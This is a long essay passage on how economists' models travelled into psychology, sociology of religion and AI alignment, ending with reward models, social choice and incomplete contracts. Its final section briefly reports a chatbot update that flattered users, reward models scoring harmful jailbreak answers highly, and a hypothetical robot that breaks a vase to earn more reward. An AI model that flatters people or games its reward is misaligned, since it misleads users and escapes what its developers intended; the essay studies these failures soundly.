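Earlier attempts to bring psychology into economics had much less effect. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, was using the term "behavioral economics" by 1947 and surveyed consumers about their plans and expectations. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that people usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, but economists mostly cited the 1955 paper of his that was closest to their own mathematics.

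Svorenčík and Truc (2022), in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*, report several explanations for why economists were more receptive to Kahneman and Tversky than to Katona. Katona's disdain for maximizing models put economists off, as James Tobin wrote in 1972. Kahneman and Tversky still modeled people as maximizing a function, and they still treated expected utility theory as the right way to choose, even if people did not follow it. Their work also came at a better time, when economists had become less confident in their foundations and more interested in evidence.

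The economist Richard Thaler worked closely with Kahneman to win over other economists. In 1987 he began a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which economists in every specialty read. A typical column described experiments that contradicted the standard model, then presented a modified utility function that fitted the results.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started a programme in behavioral economics in 1984. It was meant to support both Simon's approach and Kahneman and Tversky's, but by 1985 Kahneman and Tversky's dominated. The Russell Sage Foundation joined the programme and continued it after Sloan withdrew in 1989. When Russell Sage decided to close the programme in 1992, Eric Wanner, the psychologist who ran the foundation, wrote that the programme's main achievement was to demonstrate "systematic exceptions" to the standard model. The foundation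 then set up the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, whose members promoted the field and organized summer schools for young researchers. Svorenčík and Truc note that it also acted as a gatekeeper.

Thaler and his allies also chose their journals carefully. The *Journal of Behavioral Economics* had existed since 1972, but neither Thaler nor Kahneman published in it. They wanted to persuade readers of the leading general journals, and work in a specialist journal would have been easier to ignore. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler in 2017.

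### How much psychology economists imported

As behavioral economics grew, its members individually drew less on psychology. In a 2022 citation study, Truc found that the links had weakened since the 1980s, when a handful of people worked intensively across the two disciplines. Total contact between the disciplines nevertheless increased. For example, if ten behavioral economics articles a year each cited 20 works of psychology, and later 200 articles a year each cited eight, citations per article would fall but the annual total would rise from 200 to 1,600. Behavioral economists also turned to management research and other fields, although they still drew on psychology more than the average economist did.

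*Forty years of behavioral economics* dates the decline from the 1990s and describes the field as shaped heavily by theoretical work, despite its reputation as mostly empirical. *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology* (2022) argues that economists have been moving towards quantitative sociologists instead, partly because of their interest in networks.

The fall in citations matters more if economists had not already taken what they needed from psychology, as Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue in *As-If Behavioral Economics*. Taken literally, prospect theory describes someone who transforms every probability and every outcome, multiplies them, adds up the results, and does the same for each option. That is more work than expected utility theory requires, and hardly anyone believes that people do it. Berg, an economist, and Gigerenzer, a psychologist, see prospect theory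 as the latest stage of a "repair program" in which theorists changed the quantities but kept multiplying and adding them. Mathematicians once thought that a sensible person would maximize average winnings. When a game with an infinite average prize turned out to be worth very little to most people, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. When Allais's example contradicted expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky transformed the probabilities as well.

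Berg and Gigerenzer say the same of David Laibson's model of impatience, which multiplies the value of everything in the future by one extra number. If that number is 0.8, $110 tomorrow counts as $88, so a person takes $100 today. If both payments are a month further off, the $100 counts as $80 and the $110 still counts as $88, so he prefers to wait the extra day. The model captures a familiar inconsistency, but it does not describe how he decides. Adding such a number can only improve a model's fit to existing data, so a better fit is weak evidence for the model. The real test is whether it predicts choices that the researcher did not use to set the number. Green and Shapiro had made a similar complaint about models of voting.

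Gigerenzer prefers to look for the simple rules people follow. With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, he proposed one in 2006 for choosing between gambles.

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
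3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger prize.

In the first of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, so someone following the rule takes the certain 3,000. In the second, the chances of winning nothing are close, at 75 and 80 per cent, so they choose the gamble with the larger prize. The rule thus predicts the majority choice in both questions without multiplying payoffs by probabilities.

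Behavioral economists can reply that an added number makes their models useful to other economists. A researcher can test loss aversion by checking whether the weight on losses is greater than one, then use that weight in a model of wages or share prices. A rule for comparing two gambles is much harder to use this way. Prospect theory has also passed some tests of prediction. In an experiment that Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur reported in 2012, people chose between gambles in two sessions a week apart. Prospect theory, fitted to each person's choices in one session, predicted their choices in the other better than several simple rules did. The theory can therefore predict choices even if people don't do its calculations in their heads.

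The reply is weaker where economists have to decide what counts as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman described choice as two steps, framing the options and then valuing them, and acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing. An investor whose $50 share rose to $80 and then fell to $70 may feel that she is $20 ahead or $10 behind. The formula implies different behaviour in the two cases, so an economist has to find out how she sees her position. If he doesn't, he can pick whichever reference point, $50 or $80, fits what she did, which gives him much of the freedom that Stigler and Becker had disliked in explanations based on taste.

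### How the findings have held up

The experiments behind prospect theory have replicated well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and a large international team put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94 per cent of the items, although some effects were smaller. The questions were again hypothetical, so the study supports the original patterns of choice more than it supports any particular formula.

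The size of loss aversion is less certain. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and two colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average weight on losses of about 1.96. Lukasz Walasek and two colleagues re-analysed the raw data from a smaller group of experiments and got 1.31. Ignoring the exponent and the decision weights, someone with the first weight would want a possible gain of $196 to risk losing $100, and someone with the second would want $131. Both would refuse the $110 gamble, as would anyone with a weight above 1.1. But an economist predicting how workers respond to a pay cut would get very different results with the two weights.

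The evidence is more disputed for nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that neither forbid any option nor much alter its price. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularized them in *Nudge* (2008), and many governments set up units to try them. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large American units, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the units' trials.

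DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points to a take-up rate of 20 per cent, and researchers test it on two groups of 200 people. Chance will often move the result by 4 points, so the result is statistically significant only if it reaches about 8 points. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see effects of 8 points or more from a nudge that adds 1.4. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The units mainly changed letters and e-mails, while some academic trials changed what happens to people who do nothing.

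Two 2022 papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* differed more sharply. Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but warned of some publication bias. Maximilian Maier and five colleagues corrected the same data for that bias and estimated 0.04, with a range that included zero. The government trials are better evidence because DellaVigna and Linos had every result, published or not. Their effect of 1.4 points is far smaller than the effects reported in journals, but clearly above zero, and may be worth having when the nudge is a reworded letter.

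Even the effect of the best-known success, enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, now appears smaller than it first did. Automatic enrolment greatly increases how many employees join. But in 2024 James Choi, Laibson and three colleagues studied its long-run effects in nine American plans. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew their savings, and automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income.

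Apparent fraud has damaged trust in the wider field. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors, including Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. In 2020 the same authors, with two others, reported that they had failed to replicate the result. The next year the blog Data Colada examined the 2012 paper's experiment on car insurance customers. The customers' reported mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, a pattern real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper. Ariely, who had handled the insurer's data, denied fabricating anything. In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in another of the paper's experiments, which Gino had overseen, and in three of her other papers. She denies misconduct, but Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Prospect theory does not depend on any of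 these studies, and many independent teams have tested it.

### Whose standards applied

Economists tested psychologists' findings by their own standards before accepting them. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott of Caltech set out to discredit a finding called preference reversal, in which people choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. They listed thirteen possible explanations. One was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, whose reputation for deceiving participants might have made people second-guess the experiment. Another was that most earlier studies had not paid people according to their choices. Grether and Plott removed both problems, but the reversals persisted.

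Experimental economists still ban deception. They also still insist on real payments, a rule they trace to the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Kahneman and Tversky relied increasingly on hypothetical questions. In 1992 they defended this by citing Camerer's experiments with several hundred people, who gave essentially the same answers whether or not they played the gambles for money.

Economists had not accepted similar conditions when they entered other fields. Becker, for example, did not first have to persuade criminologists by their own methods, and criminologists later adapted the idea of choice to their field. Psychologists, by contrast, did much of the work of translating their findings for economists. Tversky had trained at Michigan, where psychologists were already studying decisions mathematically, and he could state a psychological finding as a violation of an axiom of rational choice.

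These terms were useful because an opponent's failed attempt to remove an effect is stronger evidence than another demonstration by its supporters. They also favoured findings that fitted a utility function. Katona's interviews and Simon's studies of how people search for options did not fit one, and economists made much less use of them.

Some behavioral economists have since turned to other disciplines to judge their work. Truc (2025), in *The Disciplinary Mobility of Core Behavioral Economists*, followed eight leading figures and found that the psychologists moved towards the centre of economics while some economists moved out of it. Publishing outside economics freed these economists from some of the discipline's assumptions about how people ought to choose, but weakened their connection with its main concerns. Camerer, Laibson and Ernst Fehr have published more than half of their recent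 work outside economics journals, while Rabin has urged behavioral economists to return to the central questions of economics.

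## Whether a general tool justifies entering another discipline

Economists who entered other disciplines gave general reasons why their tools should work there. Philosophers of science have argued about those reasons since the 1990s. Economic models of religion are a useful case for judging the arguments, because they include one fairly successful theory and one that rested on a statistical mistake.

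### Reasons for entry

Becker argued in 1976 that the economic approach covers all human behaviour, since people everywhere have to choose between uses of limited time and money. In *Economics Imperialism*, the philosopher Mäki (2008) quotes a similar claim by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who called ideas such as scarcity and cost "truly universal in applicability".

Scarcity may well be universal, but a universal condition can explain a difference in behaviour only if the condition itself varies. An hour away from work, for example, costs a surgeon more in lost earnings than it costs a student. Economists still have to show that such differences in cost, rather than differences in belief or custom, account for what people do in a particular field.

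Stigler and Lazear also appealed to the success of economics. Lazear thought it had passed a market test because it attracted students and the attention of policymakers. A market test works well when buyers soon notice a fault, as they do with a lamp that doesn't light, but a scholar may use a faulty model for decades without noticing, especially if the colleagues who review his papers use it too. Mäki argues in a later article, *Scientific Imperialism*, that scholars may also adopt an inferior explanation because it is fashionable or comes from a high-status discipline.

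A more serious case for entry comes from the philosophy of science. Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that scientists explain the world by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, so a theory that covers more kinds of facts explains more. William Whewell had made a stronger claim in 1847, that a theory is especially likely to be true if it explains facts its inventor did not have in mind. Economists worked out the theory of choice for markets and only later applied it to crime and marriage, so on Whewell's view each success elsewhere should increase our confidence in it.

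Mäki accepts unification as a goal but distinguishes two forms. In derivational unification, we derive facts about different things from the same formula. For example, one formula describes both a bank balance that earns a fixed rate of interest and a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour, though they grow for different reasons. In ontological unification, we find one cause behind different things, as Newton did when he explained the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon. Only ontological unification shows that the world is less varied than it looked.

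Some economists have been content with the weaker form. Mäki quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote that the test of utility maximization is "What does it tie together, where does it lead?" rather than whether it is plausible. Mäki thinks expansion into another discipline is justified if it uncovers common causes, but not if it only produces more derivations.

He also argues that a theory that explains tooth brushing and dish washing isn't better than one that explains famines and revolutions, even if it covers more subjects. Newcomers should also be modest, he says, because tests in the social sciences rarely settle anything. Becker conceded part of this in an interview, saying that he did not "frequently encounter decisive evidence against rationality" because the idea was flexible and data were often limited. Mäki later added that newcomers should win by open argument, not by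 the prestige of their discipline. He admits that it is difficult to tell whether any actual case meets all these conditions.

### A model away from home

The philosopher Dupré's *Against Scientific Imperialism* (1994) was much less accommodating. One of its examples was a book on AIDS by Posner and the economist Tomas Philipson, who treated risky sex as a trade from which both parties expect to gain. They argued that voluntary HIV testing might increase the spread of the disease. Suppose a selfish man values a casual encounter at $100 and would pay $1 million to avoid infection. If he thinks the encounter carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of infection, its expected cost is $200 and he declines. If a test shows that he is already infected, that cost disappears and he accepts.

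Philipson and Posner granted that some people want to avoid infecting others, so the overall effect of testing was an open question, but they leaned towards thinking it was harmful. Later evidence suggests the opposite. In 2005 Gary Marks and colleagues reviewed American studies and found that unprotected sex with partners not already infected was about two-thirds less common among people who knew they had HIV than among infected people who did not know. The model had identified a possible effect, but the overall effect depended on how much people cared about their partners, which could not be worked out from the model.

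Dupré concluded from such cases that a model differs from a law of nature, which is more impressive the more it covers. Scientists build a model to fit a particular kind of situation, and it usually fits worse as they move it further away. A buyer of oil will take any barrel of the same grade, but someone in love won't accept a close substitute for the person they love. An economist who models marriage as a market therefore has to leave out something that plainly affects whom people marry.

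Mäki replied that nobody can measure how far a model is from its original field without asking whether it works in the new one. Newton's laws apply to both an apple tree and a distant galaxy, despite the distance between them. Bad models also fail in their original fields, and a rule against risky applications would have prevented the successful ones too. These are good arguments against banning entry into other disciplines, but Dupré's argument still gives newcomers a reason to check how the new setting differs from the old one.

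The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the word "template" for an equation that scientists apply in many fields, and stresses that each template rests on assumptions that justified it where it was first built. Scientists who borrow a template therefore need to check whether those assumptions hold in the new field. The compound interest formula works for a bank balance because the bank pays the same rate however large the balance is. If a colony of 1,000 bacteria kept doubling every hour, it would have nearly 17 billion cells after a day, but in a small dish the bacteria would run out of food first. A biologist who borrowed the formula without asking what keeps the growth rate constant would not know to look at the food supply when it failed.

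Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers add that scientists usually carry over an idea along with the mathematics. Physicists developed the Ising model to explain how a magnet forms when each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Other researchers later applied it to networks of neurons and to people who copy each other's opinions, because they already thought of these as systems of parts that influence their neighbours. The idea helps researchers see where a template might be useful, but it can also lead them to overlook differences, such as the fact that people, unlike atoms, often choose their neighbours.

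A newcomer therefore has to find out what each term in the equation corresponds to in the new field, whether the original assumptions hold there, and whether a familiar measurement still measures the same thing. This requires knowledge of that field, even when the mathematics is unchanged.

### What specialists lose and what they can learn

Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh worried in 2009 that a field economists enter may miss progress its own members would have made, and that those members may neglect human values their work used to express. For example, a council that judges a cemetery only by what visitors would pay to enter it has changed the question as well as the method. Dupré cites some evidence that economics can also change how people behave. Robert Frank and two colleagues tested students before and after an introductory course, and found that microeconomics students became less cooperative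 while astronomy students became slightly more so.

Mäki answers that such losses are possible but not inevitable, and that a field may gain more than it loses. If one school of thought controls a discipline, its members may overlook better explanations until an outsider breaks the monopoly. Researchers have to check case by case whether this happens.

Coase expected specialists to displace most of the economists who had entered their disciplines. In a paper given in 1975, Coase (1978) argued that a discipline's subject holds it together in the long run, because techniques spread. Economists might bring a better technique to sociology or political science, but specialists there could learn it if it was useful, and they would still know more about the subject. He also thought economists owed much of their success to the "measuring rod of money". Prices and incomes are easy to count, but an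 economist who studies voting or worship usually has to work without them. He did expect economists to keep studying subjects closely tied to the economy, such as parts of the law.

Utset (1995), in *Back to School with Coase*, objected that Coase underrated technique. Facts are easy to pass on, but a method of solving problems is not. A student can memorize the rules of calculus, for example, and still fail the exam. Utset also thought Coase overestimated the competition between disciplines and underestimated their cooperation.

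The record supports Coase best in political science, where Riker's students learned game theory and soon did most of the modelling, and where Ostrom combined game theory with fieldworkers' findings. It supports him less on the family, where economists still do much of the formal work. His argument about money has also weakened, since economists now work with large records of births, convictions and votes, which they can count without prices.

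### Why strict churches thrive

Scholars in several disciplines had studied religion for decades before many economists took an interest in it, as the economist Iannaccone (1998) acknowledged in a survey of the field. One of their puzzles was why people join groups that ban alcohol, dancing or ordinary clothes. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, argued that such rules can benefit rational members. Members of a congregation produce much of what it offers, such as singing, company and help in illness, so the congregation suffers from free-riders who enjoy these things without contributing. Because a person's commitment is hard to observe, the congregation can instead look at whether she follows visible rules, such as those about clothes.

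Suppose a church has 60 committed members, who take part fully, and 40 casual ones, who do little. Belonging is worth $50 a week to each member if everyone takes part, and proportionately less if only some do, so at present it is worth $30. The church then adopts a strange style of dress. This costs a committed member only $10 a week in embarrassment, because she spends most of her spare time with other members. It costs a casual member $60, which is more than the church could be worth to him, so he leaves. Everyone who remains takes part fully, and each now gets $50 minus $10, or $40.

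The rule can also change how people who stay behave. Someone who would look odd at a party has less reason to go and more reason to spend the evening at church. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) quotes Iannaccone as saying that potential members must "participate fully or not at all".

In the model, a rule can be too strict. If it cost committed members $25 a week instead of $10, they would be left with $25, less than if they had kept the free-riders. The model also explains some kinds of church better than others. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, writes that it elegantly explains the success of strict groups but has a gap, and offers a theory of churches that ask less of their members.

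In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde attributed about three-quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestant churches, among Americans born between 1903 and 1973, to women in conservative churches having more children. Strict churches may therefore have more active members for the reasons Iannaccone gave, but have grown mainly because those members had more children.

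Iannaccone assumed no special religious motives, and he also applied his model to fraternities, political parties and communes. Comparing religious and secular groups can therefore test whether the same cause operates in both. The anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes tended to last longer if they demanded more of their members, as the model predicts, but secular communes did not. Free-riding presumably threatens both kinds, so sacrifice seems to work partly through something only religious groups have, such as shared rituals or a belief that God requires it.

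### Counting denominations as competitors

In 1988, Roger Finke and Rodney Stark made a bolder claim about whole cities. They proposed that religious variety increases participation. Sociologists had generally followed Peter Berger, who argued that variety should reduce participation because each religion seems less plausible when people live among many others. According to McBride (2004), Berger's view had gone largely unchallenged until then. Finke and Stark compared churches to firms. They reasoned that where many denominations compete, each has to work harder to attract members, so more people should join one.

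They measured religious variety, or pluralism, with

P = 1 − Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of church members who belong to denomination i. P is one minus the antitrust agencies' concentration index, so ten denominations of equal size score 0.9.

Chaves and Gorski (2001), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, describe the dispute that followed over Finke and Stark's data on the 150 largest American cities in 1906. Finke and Stark expected pluralism to correlate positively with church membership, but the correlation was −0.40. It became positive only when they held constant the percentage of each city's population that was Catholic. Kevin Breault objected that this percentage was so closely correlated with the pluralism index (−0.88) that no one could separate their effects. Finke and Stark replied that Catholic churches served many different communities and so contained a hidden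 pluralism.

Three imaginary towns, each with 1,000 adults, show what was wrong.

| Town | Catholics | Methodists | Baptists | Adults in a church | Pluralism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 60% | 0.50 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 0.625 |
| C | 400 | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0.625 |

Even if no church's size affected any other's, a researcher who compared towns A and B would find fewer churchgoers in the more pluralistic town, and might conclude that Berger was right. Comparing A with C would suggest that Finke and Stark were right. Both results follow from arithmetic alone, because total membership rises and pluralism falls when the largest church has more members, but both rise when small churches have more members. Holding the Catholic percentage constant means comparing towns like A and C, so it makes a result that favours the competition theory more likely.

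Daniel Olson demonstrated part of this in 1999 by inventing a denomination of moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons. Controlling for its size also turned the correlation positive, although nobody had reason to think this combination mattered. In 2002 David Voas, Olson and Alasdair Crockett showed in *Religious pluralism and participation* that the problem was general. Even if pluralism has no effect on membership, the two will usually be correlated, and the sign of the correlation depends on how the sizes of the denominations vary between places.

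By then, Chaves and Gorski had counted 193 analyses of the question in 26 publications. Of these, 60 found a positive relationship, 86 found a negative one and 47 found no significant relationship. They concluded that the evidence did not support the competition theory as a general claim. Voas and colleagues advised researchers to abandon almost all the results, including the negative ones that had seemed to support Berger.

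The mistake shows what can go wrong when researchers apply a template from another discipline. An economist studying an industry can compare the concentration of firms with their prices, which are not part of the index. Researchers studying religion compared the index with total church membership, which they had added up from the same numbers they used to calculate the index. They also needed to show that the denominations were competing. If ten equally large immigrant groups each have their own church and would never consider another, the index is 0.9 but no church has a rival.

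Repairing the research has been slow. In *A Formalization and Test of the Religious Economies Model*, Montgomery observed that the theory had never had a formal model, although it came from a comparison with firms. He proposed counting one place as more competitive than another if it has all of the other's denominations plus others. This avoids the arithmetic problem because it ignores church size, but variety may still result from demand. *Pluralism as Outcome* argues that places with more potential members and more varied preferences support more kinds of churches.

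*Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* followed the same counties from 1980 to 1990 and found a positive relationship between the two. But following places over time does not by itself remove the problem. If town A became town C over ten years, pluralism and membership would rise together even if competition had no effect. *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets*, which relates diversity to later changes in participation, reports that the problem has largely stalled research on the question since 2002.

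### Which arguments survive

The argument from adoption is the weakest. By 1997 supporters of the market approach to religion were treating the link between pluralism and participation as its central discovery, and dozens of scholars had tested the link without noticing the arithmetic problem. The question's appeal to so many scholars was not evidence that the answer was right.

The fact that scarcity is universal explained little, even in the successful model. Iannaccone's explanation depends on particular facts about congregations, above all that members produce the benefits themselves and can hide a lack of effort. Where those facts hold, the argument from unification has some force, because free-riding is a cause that churches share with other groups. The communes suggest, however, that the remedy is less general than the cause. The competition theory never met the same standard, because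 nobody had shown that the index used for both churches and firms measured the same process in each.

Dupré was right to be suspicious of the transferred index, but a general refusal to let economists in would also have excluded the theory of strict churches and would probably have left Berger's view unchallenged for longer. Sociologists of religion lost more than a decade of work to the dispute over a single number, the kind of loss Clarke and Walsh feared, but in the process they discovered that the evidence on both sides was worthless.

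Coase's prediction needs the largest revision. Finke and Stark, sociologists who knew a great deal about American churches, had learned the newcomers' approach, as Coase expected specialists would, but their knowledge of the subject did not keep them from misusing the index. Other specialists found the mistake by working out how the index behaves when churches differ in size. Anyone could have done this in 1988 by using a few hypothetical towns.

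## Economic models in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. Alignment researchers have borrowed economists' models of choice, contracts and agency. Like the sociologists who used an index of market concentration to study churches, they have to check whether each term still measures what it did in economics.

### Scoring answers

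A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text, and at that stage its answers can be repetitive or harmful. By 2023 the leading companies corrected this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

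P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with the same score, that 73 per cent will prefer an answer with a one-point lead, and that 88 per cent will prefer one with a two-point lead.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. The economist Daniel McFadden later made a version of it a standard tool for studying choices such as how people travel to work. Economists read r as a utility, with random noise added to each choice. They usually let the utility depend on who is choosing, since a rich commuter may pay more than a poor one to save ten minutes. A standard reward model takes only the question and the answer as inputs, so it treats all the raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. This assumption is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but much less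 so when they disagree about abortion.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it would win any majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs will rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. A averages 60 per cent. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70, so B comes first.

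The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores fits all three rows. The raters' unanimous preference for B over C raises B's score, so the compromise scores put B slightly above A. Training can then magnify this small lead. If a chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, and the developer's training multiplies score differences by ten, the chatbot will end up giving B about 21 times as often as A.

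B may still be the better answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and that critics think this rewards blandness. But developers seldom choose the rule deliberately. Many have several raters judge each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict. The answers are then ranked by how many of these pairwise votes they win, and A comes first.

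The winner can also depend on how many versions of an answer the language model produces. If A appears in four wordings that raters like equally, each wording averages 54 per cent and B averages 52, so A comes first. Language models produce many near-duplicates like these. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

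The 60 per cent could also make A win by lying. If they ranked B last instead of second, B's average would drop to 40 per cent. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users who wanted to change a chatbot's politics might.

### How much people care

The scores do not measure how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. Suppose these users are 80 per cent of the total, and that reading about the grant lowers the utility of each by 1 unit and raises that of each poorer student by 50. Mentioning the grant would raise average utility by 9.2 units, but the comparisons would show only that 80 per cent of users preferred answers without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues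 proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

The researchers also tested what happens when developers combine two standards. In a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the cases and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the judgments about harm did so for 4 per cent, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers.

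The researchers then trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This penalizes answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. The better of the two versions rated the harmful answer higher for 13 per cent of the prompts and judged helpfulness almost as accurately as the ordinary combined model. The experiment supports the diagnosis, but the researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models.

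A reward model can even rank answers against a unanimous preference. Suppose a crude model scores answers only by length, and raters compare answers of 100, 110 and 300 words. All the raters prefer the 300-word answer to the other two, and the 100-word answer to the 110-word one. The model will fit most of these comparisons by rewarding length, so it will score the 110-word answer above the 100-word one. Real reward models use far more features, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the same failure can occur with any number of fixed features if the score is a weighted sum of them. By economists' standard of Pareto efficiency, this is a worse fault than choosing B over A.

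### Borrowing from voting theory

Social choice theory studies rules for combining many people's preferences. Arrow founded its modern form in 1951 by proving that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options, except making one person a dictator, meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers were already combining preferences, but opaquely, and should learn from decades of research on the problem. They expected the result to be fairer, less likely to miss something important and more widely accepted. They proposed, among other things, having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings by a rule the developer states openly. They also proposed predicting how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combining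 the predictions for a sample that represents everyone the system affects.

Conitzer and colleagues also noted that voting theory fits badly when a question has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, unlike an election with a short list of candidates. They doubted, too, that people always have settled preferences to report. A developer who corrects an apparently inconsistent answer may be removing information or an inconvenient opinion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the language model itself changes while developers are collecting the comparisons.

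Halpern and colleagues review newer methods that do not use a single score. In Nash learning, the developer trains the chatbot towards the answer, or mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat on average in a direct comparison. This method chooses A in the example with three answers. If the majorities form a cycle, as they can on a council, the chatbot varies its answers. Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one would also help. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that does not care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two can under some conditions.

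Much of this work comes from computer scientists who have learned the theory themselves, as Coase would have expected. The work consists largely of theorems, which show that the choice of rule can matter a great deal but not how much it changes the chatbots people now use.

### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, objected to the assumption that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences. They argued that rational choice theory describes people poorly and that a preference ranking omits the reasons behind it. A person may also hold values that she cannot weigh on one scale, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer. They proposed that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant. A doctor, for example, does not simply prescribe whatever the patient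 would rate most highly. They also proposed that the people the system affects negotiate those standards. This approach still needs a way to settle disagreements about the standards, so it does not make social choice theory redundant.

Souter's complaint against Robbins, that people's ends change with experience, applies with more force here because a chatbot can influence the preferences by which people judge it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers define alignment only as satisfying expressed preferences, they cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users' genuine approval was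 a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them.

Developers now rely less on raters' comparisons than they did in 2023. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and an AI system uses them to compare answers. People then disagree instead about who should write the principles and which should prevail when two conflict. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used such checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, but it still used reward models based on human preferences to train the model to be helpful and harmless more generally. The theorems about pooled preferences therefore matter more for questions of value on which people disagree than for questions with a plainly right or wrong answer.

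### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that an AI system's reward function is incomplete in the same way. It covers only what the developer thought of, so the system may do something harmful in a case the developer overlooked.

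Suppose a robot earns a point for every box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. Going round the vase takes longer, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would go round it even if his contract did not mention vases. He knows that his employer would object, a court would probably hold him responsible, and other people would think badly of him. Courts and norms fill the gap in his contract, much as norms governed straying cattle in Shasta County whatever the law was. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI systems that can work out what such norms require.

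The comparison also helps explain why adding a reward can make things worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers paid for a task that is easy to measure may neglect one that is hard to measure. A teacher paid for test results may stop teaching anything not on the test. Sometimes the employer does best to weaken the incentive and let the teacher's own sense of the job guide her, which assumes that she cares about something besides the money. If an AI system only maximized its reward, halving every reward would change nothing, because the same behaviour would still earn the most. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, so weaker rewards do preserve more of its earlier behaviour.

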